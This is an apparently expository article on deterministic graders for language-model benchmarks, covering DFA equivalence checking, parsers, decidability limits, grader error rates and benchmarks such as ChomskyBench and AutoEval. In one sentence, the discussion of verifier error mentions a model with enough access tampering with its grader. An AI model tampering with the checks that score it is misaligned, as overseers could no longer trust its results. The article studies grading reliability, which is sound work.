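# Automata, parsers and other deterministic verifiers as graders for language-model benchmarks

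## Three ways to grade an answer, and the claim of mathematical certainty

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions and a procedure for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the questions, score each answer as right or wrong, and report the share of right answers. The grader is whatever turns an answer into a score. On a multiple-choice test, it only has to compare two letters. It has to do much more when the model writes a program, a proof or a description of a machine, because no answer key can list the endless forms a correct answer can take.

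Benchmark builders mostly use one of three graders for such answers. A deterministic verifier is a program that applies a formal rule to an answer and always gives the same verdict for the same input. A test suite is a finite set of inputs with expected outputs, run against the program or machine the model wrote. A model judge is a language model asked whether the answer is correct. In April 2026, Dong and colleagues claimed that deterministic verifiers give grading the certainty of mathematics. A small exercise from the theory of computation introduces most of the terms needed to examine that claim.

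### One small task and three graders

The benchmark in *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, 2026) has language models build automata. One exercise is to write a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that accepts exactly those strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and a language, in the technical sense, is any set of strings. A DFA is a machine with finitely many states and exactly one next state for each state and input symbol. It reads a string once from left to right and accepts it if it finishes in an accepting state. Formally, a DFA consists of a set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that maps each pair of state and symbol to a state, a start state q₀ and a set F of accepting states.

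Two states are enough here:

| State | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even (start) | odd | even | yes |
| odd | even | odd | no |

On the string abab, this machine moves to "odd" on the first a, stays there on the first b, moves back to "even" on the second a, stays there on the last b, and accepts. On the empty string, it stays in "even" and accepts, since zero is an even number.

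Suppose a model writes an automaton that doesn't count zero as an even number. The automaton adds a third state as the start, which is non-accepting and goes to "odd" on an a and back to itself on a b. It correctly accepts strings with two, four or six a's, but wrongly rejects b, bb and the empty string.

A careless test suite misses this error. The three-state machine would pass a test of only five strings: aa, aba and baab, which it should accept, and a and bab, which it should reject. Shelat and colleagues use a validator that tries every string up to length six (127 of them over two letters) and 2,000 random strings of 7 to 15 symbols, and at least two reviewers then inspect each machine by hand. This would expose the forgotten zero immediately. They concede, however, that a bounded test is not a proof. For example, a machine that counts a's correctly up to fifteen and rejects every string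 with more would pass the automated stage, so the reviewers would have to catch the error.

A deterministic verifier can grade a model's DFA without sample strings by comparing it with a reference DFA. It feeds both machines the same symbols and tracks the pair of states they are in. Both machines are finite, so there are only finitely many pairs. The program checks every pair that some string can reach, looking for one where only one machine accepts. For the three-state answer, the starting pair meets this condition, so the empty string is the counterexample. If the search finds no such pair, the two machines agree on every string. This establishes equivalence, which means that the two descriptions define the same language. Membership is the narrower question of whether one given string belongs to a language.

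The pair search also accepts correct answers with an unusual structure. For example, a four-state machine that counts a's modulo four and accepts on remainders zero and two has more states than it needs. A grader that compared its transition table with the reference's would reject it, but the pair search accepts it because the two machines agree in all four reachable pairs.

Teachers had this kind of grader well before anyone needed it for language models. In *Automated Grading of DFA Constructions* (2013), Alur, D'Antoni and colleagues treated exact equivalence checking of student DFAs as existing technology and worked on how to award partial marks. When they compared their tool with human graders, they found several cases in which the same person had given two identical DFAs different marks. In another case, two student DFAs looked different but accepted the same wrong language; a human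 grader gave them different marks, while the tool gave them the same mark. *Automated Grading of Automata with ACL2s* (2023) describes a later tool that also covers more powerful machines and shows students inputs their automaton misclassifies.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) defines a model judge as a powerful language model paired with judging instructions in its prompt. For the exercise above, the prompt would hold the task, the model's transition table and perhaps the reference machine. The judge catches the forgotten zero only if it happens to trace the empty string, and a second run may give a different result. Unlike a test suite or a DFA comparison, however, a judge can grade an explanation written in ordinary English. *TuringQ* (Zahraei and Asgari, 2024) needed this because about a third of its 4,006 questions on the theory of computation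 ask for explanations or descriptions. Its judge, the small model Llama 3 8B, scored answers from one to four. In 77.8% of cases, it agreed with the majority of three human experts on whether an answer was valid. Judges have improved a great deal since, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

### Where the right answer comes from

All three graders need a source of correct results, which software testers call a test oracle. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, and testers call the difficulty of obtaining an oracle the test oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the problem with a function named isLeapYear. A tester who runs it on 1900 and gets "false" can tell whether that is right only by knowing that a century year must be divisible by 400 to be a leap year. That rule is public, but for most real programs nobody has the right outputs in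 advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort.

Mughal and Bilal separate the source of a verdict's authority (what one would cite to defend it) from the mechanism that computes the verdict, a distinction that is useful well beyond software testing. The term "model judge" describes only the mechanism. Its verdict may rest on a written requirement, on criteria that a person supplied, or only on what the model learned in training. Of the 83 studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed, just over half reach a verdict without any external specification.

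In the DFA exercise, all three graders can depend on the same two-state reference machine, which somebody writes after reading the English sentence. The deterministic verifier compares answers with that machine exactly, the test suite takes its expected outputs from it, and the judge may have it in the prompt. If the person who wrote it forgot about zero, the verifier and the test suite will both penalise the correct answer, and the judge may too. The reference machine is a specification, a formal statement of what counts as a correct answer. A deterministic verifier applies a specification but doesn't supply one, so it leaves the oracle problem to whoever writes the specification.

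Graders err in two directions. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the grader marks correct, and a false rejection is a correct answer that the grader marks wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors in the automatic checkers that score models during training, and they define both as conditional probabilities. Write α for the probability that a wrong answer passes and β for the probability that a correct one fails. A model whose true accuracy is p then receives, on average, the score

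p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

With α at 5% and β at 10%, a model that is right 20% of the time scores 22%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 73%, so a true gap of 60 points shrinks to 51. The formula assumes that α and β are the same for every model, but they may differ in practice, if only because models format their answers differently. Gupta and Joshi write that "a verifier is not an oracle", and they mean this to apply to deterministic checkers as much as to other verifiers.

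### From finite automata to Turing machines

ChomskyBench, the benchmark for which Dong and colleagues make their claim, is based on the Chomsky hierarchy, a four-level classification of languages that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1956. Each level above the lowest contains all the languages of the level below it and corresponds to a type of machine with more memory.

The regular languages, those that some DFA recognises, are at the bottom of the Chomsky hierarchy. A regular expression is a pattern that describes such a language. For example, b\*(ab\*ab\*)\* describes the strings of a's and b's that have an even number of a's, where the star means "repeat any number of times, including none".

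No DFA recognises the set of strings made of some number of a's followed by equally many b's (ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on), because a machine with finitely many states can't keep track of an unlimited number of a's. A context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for rewriting one symbol at a time, can describe these strings with two rules: S becomes aSb, or S becomes nothing. A parser is a program that decides whether a string follows a grammar and, if so, gives its structure. For aabb it would report an inner pair ab wrapped in an outer a and b, and for aab it would report failure. The type of machine that corresponds to context-free grammars is the pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. For this example, it puts a marker on the stack for each of the leading a's, then removes one for each b, and accepts if the markers run out exactly when the string ends.

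A machine with only one stack cannot recognize strings made of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. This language is context-sensitive, the third level. The machine for that level, a linear-bounded automaton, can move back and forth over its input and write on it, so it can check the counts by crossing off one a, one b and one c in each sweep.

Removing the limit on space gives the Turing machine, which has a finite control and an unlimited tape. It can carry out any algorithm, but it may never stop. For example, a Turing machine whose only instruction is to move right, whatever the symbol, runs forever. A language is recursively enumerable, the fourth level, if some Turing machine accepts exactly the strings in the language, though it may never halt on other strings. A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct yes or no answer.

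### The claim that Dong and colleagues make

ChomskyBench has 115 tasks across the four levels. About 15% come from standard textbooks, and the team wrote the rest. Each language has a size parameter n, such as the length of the string or the depth of counting, so a program can generate instances of any difficulty.

The tasks require models to recognise or generate strings and to follow a machine through its steps, and the answers are tuples, short lists of values. The paper's example uses a linear-bounded automaton for even-length palindromes, though the printed transition table is faulty. The model must give the number of steps the machine takes on the input abba, whether it accepts or rejects, and how many of each of two kinds of mark it leaves on the tape. The verifier simulates the machine and compares the four resulting values with the model's. Accuracy counts an answer as correct only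 when every value is right. The pass ratio averages the share of values that are right.

Five researchers built the benchmark in roughly 860 person-hours, working in two groups. One group wrote the formal language definitions and the programs that generate test cases with their expected answers. The other independently wrote the verifiers, such as automaton simulators and parsers. Whenever a verifier's result conflicted with a generated case, the whole team reviewed it. They included a task in the benchmark only if its generator and verifier matched perfectly.

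Dong and colleagues draw a very strong conclusion from this, claiming that their verifiers "perfectly implement" the language definitions and that the cross-check ensures "100% mathematical validity". They present this grading method as a break with existing practice, free of the subjectivity of human scoring and the "potential flakiness" of unit tests, the small test suites that programmers run against a piece of code.

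Flakiness is an odd complaint to lead with. A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next with the same code, but the five-string suite for the DFA exercise returns the same wrong verdict on the three-state machine every time. The suite is limited in this case because it is finite. Unit tests also have more to check, because they grade a program that the model wrote, which has to behave correctly on infinitely many inputs. In the palindrome illustration, the model reports on one run over one input, and a single simulation is enough to check the answer. Part of the advantage that Dong and colleagues see in their verifiers therefore comes from having chosen questions that are easier to check.

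The scores were low. OpenAI's o3 came first with an accuracy of 27.8% and a pass ratio of 56.3%, so it often got part of a tuple right and missed the rest. Qwen3-235B reached 23.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 20.9% and GPT-5 20.0%. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show what current models can do. For o3, the decline along the hierarchy is rough at best, although Dong and colleagues interpret their results as showing a strict one. It scored 33.3% on regular languages, 20.7% and 28.6% on two groups of context-free languages, 25.0% on context-sensitive languages and 21.7% on recursively enumerable languages.

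The percentages across the models are consistent with groups of 24, 29, 21, 28 and 23 tasks. With groups this small, it matters a good deal whether the grader is right on every task, because one misgraded task moves a model's score at a given level by three to five points, about as much as separates several of o3's results. The groups add up to 125 tasks, but the reported averages match only if the total number of correct answers is divided by 115. Dividing by 125 would give o3 25.6%. Some tasks may be in two groups.

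### Four premises

As an argument, the claim of certainty runs like this:

1. Decidability: an algorithm exists that determines, for any answer a model might give, whether the answer has the required property.
2. Matching: the formal rule that the algorithm applies is what the question asks.
3. Intact delivery: the answer that reaches the verifier is the answer the model gave.
4. Correct code: the verifier's program does what the algorithm says.

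Therefore every verdict is right.

If all four premises hold for a task, the grader cannot err on it. Test suites and model judges have no such guarantee. But the premises are not all mathematical. Decidability can be settled by proof, but matching depends on how people read a sentence, usually an English one. Intact delivery depends on answer extraction, the step that finds the final answer in the model's text and puts it in the form the grader reads. ChomskyBench tells models to put the answer inside a box command for this purpose. Correct code is not guaranteed either, because the grader is ordinary software and can have bugs.

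When a property is undecidable, the builder of a grader has to check something easier instead. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they generate the same language. *Effective Feedback for Introductory CS Theory* (2020) reports that the usual workaround in teaching is to compare the grammars on all strings up to length ten, a limit that experiments had shown to be enough for typical homework. Any difference this comparison finds is real, but it can miss differences that appear only in longer strings, so the grader's errors are all false acceptances.

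When the rule does not match the question, the verifier applies the wrong test, even if it runs without error. It can reject a correct answer to the question as stated, or accept one from a model that misread the question in the same way as the specification's author. Rerunning the verifier will never expose the fault, because a deterministic program gives the same verdict on the same answer every time.

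Failures of delivery mostly cause false rejections, in which the model gave the right tuple but the extraction step found nothing or found the wrong thing. They affect some models more than others, because some follow formatting instructions more closely, and so they can change the ranking of models as well as the scores. A bug in the verifier's code can cause any kind of grading error, from rejecting every answer to accepting one wrong answer on a particular input.

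ChomskyBench's two-group procedure is evidence mainly for correct code, because two programs written by different people are unlikely to contain the same mistake. It is much weaker evidence for matching, since both groups worked on languages that the first group had defined. It doesn't test delivery, because it involves no model output. Gupta and Joshi, writing about training, give a similar list of sources of verifier error, which includes wrong or incomplete reference answers, extraction and configuration, and the checker itself. They also include a source that the argument above omits, which is tampering by a model with enough access to the grader.

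Suppose decidability is settled and each of the other three premises holds for 99% of tasks, independently of the others. All three then hold for about 97% of tasks. On a benchmark of 115 tasks, the verifier could return a wrong verdict on three or four, and it would return the same wrong verdict on every run.

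## What automata and parsers can decide

Whether the decidability premise holds depends on what the grader has to check about an answer. For exercises on formal languages, the grader may have to check four things: membership, equivalence, run checking (whether a machine's run or a grammar's derivation follows the rules), and minimality (whether a description is the smallest for its language).

A two-rule grammar can generate the language of strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's. A membership exercise might be to decide whether aabb belongs to the language, or to produce a member with 20 letters. A derivation exercise would be to give the steps from S to aabb, which are S, aSb, aaSbb, aabb. If the model writes its own grammar, the grader needs an equivalence check, since a correct grammar can differ from the reference. If the exercise also requires the shortest possible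 grammar, the grader must check minimality too.

Checking a machine's run is the easiest task. The grader only has to confirm that each line follows from the previous one by a single rule, and it doesn't have to search for the run. This works for every type of machine, including Turing machines. A run is also much harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer, which random guessing gets right half the time.

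Equivalence is harder to decide because it is a statement about infinitely many strings. Minimality depends on equivalence. A program that can decide equivalence can also decide minimality, though slowly, by comparing the answer with each of the finitely many smaller descriptions.

The table gives the worst case for each type of description, where m and n are the numbers of states in the two DFAs.

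| Description | Membership | Run checking | Equivalence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFA | linear in the string's length | one pass over the run | at most m × n state pairs | about n log n steps |
| Regular expression | string length times expression length | one pass | PSPACE-complete | decidable in polynomial space |
| Deterministic pushdown automaton | linear | one pass | decidable, but with no practical bound on time | decidable, by trying all smaller machines |
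| Context-free grammar | roughly cubic | one pass | undecidable | undecidable |
| Context-sensitive grammar or linear-bounded automaton | PSPACE-complete | one pass | undecidable | undecidable |
| Turing machine | undecidable, but decidable for a fixed number of steps | one pass | undecidable | undecidable |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield one for all the others, but nobody has found one.

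These are worst cases over all descriptions of a given type, and a particular language is often much easier. For example, a program can decide the context-sensitive language of equally many a's, b's and c's just by counting. The row for regular expressions assumes the textbook operators of sequence, choice and star. Programming languages add others, and *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching, in Rocq* (2026) proves that even membership is PSPACE-complete in JavaScript's dialect.

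### Comparing two DFAs by hand

The pair search for DFAs is simple enough to do on paper. Let the reference be the two-state machine that accepts strings with an even number of a's. Suppose the model's answer accepts only strings in which the number of a's is divisible by four. Its states 0, 1, 2 and 3 track the remainder when the number of a's is divided by four. It starts in 0, moves up by one on each a, returning from 3 to 0, stays in the same state on b, and accepts only in 0.

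This time the search also records the string that led to each new pair:

| Pair (reference, answer) | Reached by | Reference | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| even, 0 | empty string | accepts | accepts |
| odd, 1 | a | rejects | rejects |
| even, 2 | aa | accepts | rejects |

The letter b adds no pairs, because neither machine changes state on it. In the third pair, one state is accepting and the other is not, so the search stops and returns aa as a counterexample.

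Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009), in *Testing the Equivalence of Regular Languages*, give a short proof that the method is correct. Let R be the set of pairs (p, q) such that some string takes the first machine to p and the second to q. The machines are equivalent if and only if the two states in every pair in R agree on acceptance. This holds because a string separates the machines exactly when it leads to a pair whose states disagree, and R contains every pair that a string can lead to. The search ends because there are at most mn pairs. The example has eight, and strings can reach four of them. The number of pairs also limits the length of the shortest counterexample, which matters for finite tests.

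A small change to the search gives a more informative verdict. *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking* (Heemstra, Martens and Wijs, 2025) describes a version that tests whether one machine accepts everything another accepts. To test whether the reference accepts everything the answer accepts, the program looks only for pairs where the answer accepts and the reference rejects. It finds none in the example, since every number divisible by four is even. A grader could then report that the answer accepts no wrong strings but misses some right ones.

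In 1971, John Hopcroft and Richard Karp found a way to avoid visiting all mn pairs. Their algorithm merges the groups of two states once it has paired them, and skips any later pair whose states already share a group. Each merger reduces the number of groups by one, so there can be at most m + n − 1 mergers. For two machines with 1,000 states each, that is at most 1,999 mergers, compared with up to a million pairs.

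Almeida and colleagues timed several versions of the equivalence algorithm on 10,000 pairs of random 50-state DFAs over two letters. The original, which checks acceptance only at the end, took 29 seconds in total and averaged 98.9 rounds per pair, out of a maximum of 99. A version that stops at the first disagreement took 6 seconds and averaged 2.6 rounds. Two random DFAs are almost never equivalent, so the faster time applies to wrong answers, but the search can't stop early on a correct one.

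The number of states is rarely an obstacle either, because the machines in a typical exercise have only a handful. Heemstra and colleagues ran the simple pair search on a graphics processor and compared a machine of 1,073,741,824 states with itself in 248 seconds. That test is well short of the worst case, because a machine compared with itself produces only as many pairs as it has states.

### Counterexamples as certificates

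Anyone who doubts the verdict on the example can run aa through both machines, which takes two steps in each, and see that the reference accepts it and the answer rejects it. Such evidence, which computer scientists call a certificate, lets a reader check the verdict without trusting the search program or repeating its work.

A reader can also check the counterexample against the original question. The string aa contains an even number of a's, so the error is in the answer. The same check would have revealed an error in the reference, so if somebody looks at them, counterexamples are useful for finding bad references as well as bad answers.

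A pass also has a certificate, the full list of pairs that the search visited, but it is longer. For the correct modulo-four machine, which accepts on remainders zero and two, the list is (even, 0), (odd, 1), (even, 2) and (odd, 3). The certificate is valid if the list contains the starting pair, the two states in each pair either both accept or both reject, and each symbol leads from every listed pair to a listed pair. With four pairs and two letters, checking the last condition takes eight lookups. These conditions ensure that every string leads to a listed pair, so the two machines accept the same strings.

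If a benchmark published such certificates, others could detect a wrong equivalence verdict caused by a bug in the search program. The program that checks a certificate can be much shorter than the one that finds it.

### Minimal automata and a benchmark that uses them

Another way to decide whether two machines are equivalent is to minimize both and compare the results. Every regular language has exactly one minimal DFA, apart from the names of the states, so the machines are equivalent if and only if their minimal DFAs have the same structure.

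Minimisation begins by separating accepting states from rejecting ones. It then splits a group whenever some symbol takes two of its members to different groups. In the modulo-four machine that accepts on 0 and 2, the groups are {0, 2} and {1, 3}. The letter a takes every member of each group into the other, so nothing splits, and the minimal machine has two states, like the reference. In the version that accepts only on 0, the groups are {0} and {1, 2, 3}. The letter a takes 3 to 0 but keeps 1 and 2 inside the larger group, so 3 splits off. In the next round 2 splits from 1, so the minimal machine has all four states.

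This also shows whether a DFA is minimal, which it is if it has no unreachable states and no two of its states end up in the same group. Minimisation is a slower way to test equivalence alone. Hopcroft's minimisation algorithm took 572 seconds on the batch of 50-state machines that Almeida and colleagues timed.

To apply either method to regular expressions, a program first has to build a DFA, which can be enormous. For example, the expression (a|b)\*a(a|b)…(a|b), where the vertical bar means "or" and the last group appears 19 times, uses 41 letters to describe the strings whose 20th letter from the end is an a. A DFA for this language has to distinguish every combination of the last 20 letters, so even the smallest has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, states.

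*AutoEval* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) uses minimal DFAs to grade a translation task. A program generates a random regular expression over the digits 0 and 1, and the model describes it in English. The same model, with its context cleared, then turns the description back into a regular expression. The grader converts both expressions into minimal DFAs and passes the model if these have the same structure. Nobody has to write a reference answer, because the generated expression serves as one. The dataset has about 20,000 expressions, with 500 at each level of complexity.

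The exact comparison catches errors that are easy to overlook. The expression 1\*0 means any number of 1s and then a 0, but one model described it as one or more 1s followed by a 0 and then wrote (1\*)10. The two expressions differ on the string 0, and their minimal DFAs have three and four states, respectively. Another model described 1\*11\* correctly but then wrote 1\*1\*1\*, which also accepts the empty string. The comparison also accepts equivalent expressions that are written differently. A model that got (1\*)\*0 and returned 1\*0 would pass, because both define the same language.

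Karia and colleagues tested 17 models on regular expressions and logical formulas, and scores generally fell as the expressions became more complex. GPT-4o produced fewer well-formed regular expressions than the much smaller Phi and Llama 3 models because it often repeated itself until it reached its output limit. When asked to judge for themselves whether two expressions were equivalent, the models were accurate only on very simple ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

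The method was computationally feasible because the automata were small. Fewer than 10% of the regular expressions have a minimal DFA with more than seven states or transitions, so none approached the million-state worst case. The benchmark also includes first-order logic, a language for statements about "all" and "some" objects, in which equivalence is undecidable. Karia and colleagues therefore set a time limit, which 0.66% of their results reached.

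The grader checks only the two ends of the translation, however, and not the English in between. A model can pass with a wrong description if it makes a second mistake that cancels the first. Karia and colleagues put the probability of this at

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)h,

where p₁ is the probability that the description is accurate, p₂ is the probability that the translation back is accurate, and h is the probability that the second mistake happens to restore the original meaning. If p₁ and p₂ are 80% and h is 10%, the result is 0.4%. But h may be much higher than that for some errors. A model that always takes the star to mean "one or more" would describe 1\*0 wrongly and then turn its own description back into 1\*0, and it would pass every time.

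### How often the worst case turns up

We can't infer from PSPACE-completeness how common hard inputs are. Kolesar, Ali and colleagues (2025) provide useful measurements in *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, although their aim was to let someone prove that two secret regular expressions are equivalent without revealing either.

Their program uses derivatives. The derivative of an expression with respect to a letter describes what can still follow that letter, so the derivative of ab|ac with respect to a is b|c. The program takes derivatives of both expressions one letter at a time and checks at each stage that either both derivatives match the empty string or neither does. This is essentially the pair search with expressions in place of states, a correspondence that Almeida and colleagues had already proved for a closely related algorithm.

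Kolesar and colleagues took 1,475 expressions, each 2 to 60 characters long, from an existing test suite. They compared all 1,087,075 pairs, allowing ten minutes for each.

| Result | Pairs | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different languages | 1,079,701 | 0.0025 seconds |
| Same language | 7,353 | 1.12 seconds |
| No verdict in ten minutes | 21 | – |

Only 21 in a million pairs timed out, but all 21 were equivalent, and Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, proved each of them so in under two seconds. A benchmark grader that scored timeouts as failures would have wrongly rejected all 21, or about one in 350 of the correct answers. The 21 timeouts also took more computing time (three and a half hours) than the other million pairs combined (about three hours).

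All 21 pairs involved the same expression, which has several stars and many alternatives, as did all 15 pairs that finished but took more than 61 seconds. A benchmark could have had serious trouble if it used this expression as a reference, and might never have seen a timeout otherwise.

Z3 did worse on some inputs. Kolesar and colleagues also ran it on 301 equivalent pairs that their own equivalence checker handled in at most 1.26 seconds each, and Z3 failed to finish eight of them in ten minutes. Since the two programs struggled with different pairs, a grader could run both and use whichever verdict came first. It should record a timeout as "no verdict" and pass the answer to a person, because scoring timeouts as wrong would mostly penalise correct answers.

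Certificates take more computation to produce for regular expressions than for DFAs. A second program by Kolesar and colleagues produced step-by-step proofs of equivalence for 7,281 of the 7,353 pairs and ran out of time on the other 72. The median proof had 652 steps. Z3 can produce proofs much faster, but they include rewriting steps without justification, so they can't serve as complete certificates.

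### Grammars and more powerful machines

Checking membership still takes little compute for context-free grammars. The CYK (Cocke-Younger-Kasami) algorithm goes through all substrings from short to long and records which grammar symbols can produce each one. For a longer substring, it tries every way of splitting it in two and looks for a rule that joins the parts. A string of 20 letters has 210 substrings and 1,330 splits to try, while a string of 200 letters has about 1.33 million splits, a thousand times as many. CYK requires the grammar to be in a special form, but the parser that Jay Earley published in 1970 accepts any context-free grammar. Both take cubic time in the worst case, but Earley's parser is faster on many grammars.

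Equivalence of context-free grammars is undecidable. This follows from the fact that no program can always tell whether a given Turing machine accepts a given input. Suppose such a program H existed. Then one could build a machine D that reads the description of any machine M, uses H to find out whether M accepts its own description, and accepts if and only if M does not. Given its own description, D would accept if and only if it didn't accept, so H cannot exist.

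The problem carries over to grammars because a Turing machine's run can be recorded as a string of tape snapshots. For any machine and input, one can construct a context-free grammar that generates every string except the correct records of accepting runs. This is possible because a single error makes a record incorrect, and a machine with one stack can find an error by comparing two neighbouring snapshots, as long as every second snapshot is written in reverse. The grammar generates all strings exactly when the Turing machine does not accept the input. A program that could decide whether this grammar is equivalent to one that generates all strings would therefore decide acceptance, which is impossible.

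A grader can still detect that two grammars differ. It can test all strings in order of length for membership in both languages and report the first one that only one grammar generates. If the grammars differ, this search will eventually find such a string. If they are equivalent, it will never end, and in general no program can determine when it has gone far enough. The teaching tools described earlier stop the search at length ten.

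Benchmark builders can sometimes get around this by restricting the form of the answer. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that equivalence is decidable for deterministic pushdown automata, a question open since the 1960s. A benchmark could ask for such an automaton instead of a grammar, and it's easy to check from the transition table that an automaton is deterministic. But the best known upper bound on the running time is a tower of exponentials, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical grader.

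No exact grader exists for context-free grammars in general, but one is possible if the reference language is chosen carefully. For example, an exercise might ask for a grammar that generates some number of a's followed by equally many b's. A program can check that the model's grammar generates only strings of a's followed by b's, because that larger language is regular. Each string is then determined by its counts of a's and b's. By a theorem of Rohit Parikh, a program can compute a finite description of the pairs of counts that the grammar produces and decide whether these are exactly the equal pairs.

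For linear-bounded automata, membership is decidable because the machine can write only on the cells of its input, so it has finitely many configurations. A configuration consists of the state, the position on the tape and the contents of the tape. The palindrome machine that Dong and colleagues use as an example has five states and six symbols that can appear on the writable cells. For abba, the tape has four writable cells and two end markers, which gives

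5 × 6 × 6⁴ = 38,880

possible configurations. If the machine ran for more steps than this, it would have repeated a configuration and would loop forever, so a simulator could stop and reject. For an input of 20 letters, the limit exceeds 4 × 10¹⁷ steps, which is useless in practice, although a working palindrome machine would finish in a few hundred.

No such limit exists for Turing machines. A simulator that has run for a billion steps can't determine in general whether the machine is about to accept or will run forever, but it can always show what a machine does in its first thousand steps.

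### What a benchmark can ask

A benchmark builder who wants exact verdicts can ask models to write DFAs or regular expressions of moderate size. For context-free and context-sensitive languages, it is safer to ask about particular strings or request a derivation. For Turing machines, the builder has to ask about runs of limited length or about machines whose behaviour has already been proved.

The builders of ChomskyBench kept its questions decidable by using only limited runs. Dong and colleagues describe their recursively enumerable level as a test of general algorithmic simulation, but they can't ask whether an arbitrary Turing machine accepts its input, since no verifier could grade that question. Grading by simulation works only if the run ends or the simulator stops at a fixed limit. The conventional programs that solve the tasks finish in under a millisecond at every level of the benchmark,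 so the runs must be short.

The name of the top level is somewhat misleading because it refers to the type of machine, not the difficulty of the question. A Turing machine can visit at most t + 1 cells in t steps, so a t-step run doesn't need the unlimited tape that makes acceptance undecidable. A 30-step run of a Turing machine can also be easier to trace than a 300-step run of a DFA. This may partly explain why o3's scores don't fall steadily from one level to the next.

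The restriction to short runs also limits what a low score can show. Dong and colleagues associate the top level with termination analysis and full formal verification, and they conclude that language models are "fundamentally unreliable" for such work. But termination analysis requires a general argument about whether a program stops on every input. A model could make mistakes when tracing a long run by hand and still find that argument, or trace every run perfectly without knowing how to prove anything about all of them.

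Benchmarks can test general arguments directly by asking the model for a formal proof. No program can decide equivalence for every pair of context-free grammars, but a proof checker can give an exact verdict on a proof that two particular grammars are equivalent. But this makes the exercise harder, because a model that writes a correct grammar but can't prove it correct will fail.

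## Finite test suites and exact equivalence

If the pair search finds no disagreement, the two DFAs agree on every string. A test suite checks only the strings it contains, and passing it usually proves nothing about the others. For DFAs, however, a finite suite can be complete, meaning every wrong answer fails at least one test. Building such a suite requires an upper bound on the number of states in the two machines. Nobody can compute a complete suite for programs in general, so coding benchmarks rely on suites that wrong programs can pass. Some of these suites also reject correct programs.

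### How long the tests must be

When two DFAs with m and n states accept different languages, the shortest string on which they disagree never takes them through the same pair of states twice, so it has at most mn − 1 symbols, or 168 for two 13-state machines. A much tighter bound is m + n − 2, which is 24 for the same machines.

The proof pools the states of both machines and sorts them into groups, much as minimisation does. After round k, two states share a group if no string of up to k symbols leads one to acceptance and the other to rejection. Round 0 uses only the empty string, so it separates accepting states from rejecting states. In each later round, two states stay together only if they shared a group in the previous round and each symbol takes them to states that also shared a group in that round.

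Take the two-state reference for an even number of a's, and the wrong answer that accepts only when the number of a's is divisible by four:

| Round | Groups |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | {even, 0}, {odd, 1, 2, 3} |
| 1 | {even, 0}, {odd, 3}, {1, 2} |
| 2 | {even}, {0}, {odd, 3}, {1}, {2} |

The two start states, "even" and 0, separate in round 2, so the shortest counterexample has two symbols. The pair search found this counterexample, the string aa.

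The limit comes from counting the groups. If a round changes nothing, no later round will either, because each starts from the same groups. Every round before that adds at least one group. Round 0 leaves two groups (if it left only one, all the states would give the same verdict and the machines would be equivalent), and the m + n states can form at most m + n groups. So at most m + n − 2 rounds can change anything. If the two start states are still together after that many rounds, no string of any length separates them. Edward Moore published an argument of this kind in 1956, for machines that produce an output in every state.

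Agreement on all strings up to length m + n − 2 therefore proves equivalence. For a two-letter alphabet, the table compares the number of these strings with the number of pairs the pair search has to check.

| States in reference and answer | Length needed | Strings | Pairs, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 6 | 127 | 16 |
| 5 and 5 | 8 | 511 | 25 |
| 12 and 12 | 22 | 8,388,607 | 144 |
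| 13 and 13 | 24 | 33,554,431 | 169 |

A computer can run 33 million short strings, but each additional state in either machine doubles the number.

### A benchmark that stopped short of the limit

The DFA-construction benchmark that Shelat and colleagues published in January 2026 tests much shorter strings than this. It has 50 factual questions about automata, 90 "seen" construction problems whose solutions the team had found online, and 180 "unseen" problems intended to be new. The team wrote 60 of the unseen problems by hand, mostly by combining conditions. One is to construct a DFA for the strings in which the fourth-to-last symbol is a and bb never comes before an a.

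A program generated the other 120 from random automata. It turned each automaton into a regular expression using Arden's theorem, by which the equation R = Q | RP has the solution R = QP\* if P does not contain the empty string. For example, if a machine starts in a state whose only incoming arrow is a loop on b, the strings that lead to this state satisfy R = ε | Rb, where ε is the empty string, so R is b\*. Solving one such equation per state gives an expression for the whole language, and the model has to turn that expression back into a DFA.

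All three models answered every factual question correctly. On the construction problems, when asked directly for the automaton, they scored as follows:

| Model | Seen problems | Unseen problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.5% | 59.12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.67% |

Shelat and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that the models succeed mainly by memory. But the seen problems are standard exercises such as "ends with ab", while 74 of the 180 unseen ones need at least 13 states, so the drop may partly reflect difficulty. Prompting also made a large difference. Gemini's score on the unseen problems rose to 54% when the team asked it to try four construction methods. None of the percentages in the table corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 90 or 180. GPT-5.1's 20.67%, for example, would be 37.2 of the 180 problems, but it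 matches 31 out of 150, so some answers may be missing from the totals.

The validator tries every string of up to six symbols. By the m + n − 2 limit, passing all of these tests proves equivalence when the reference and the answer have at most eight states between them. For the even-number exercise, the proof holds for every answer with up to six states. The references for the 74 hard problems each have at least 13 states, so these tests can't prove equivalence there, and the validator depends on its 2,000 random strings of at most 15 symbols.

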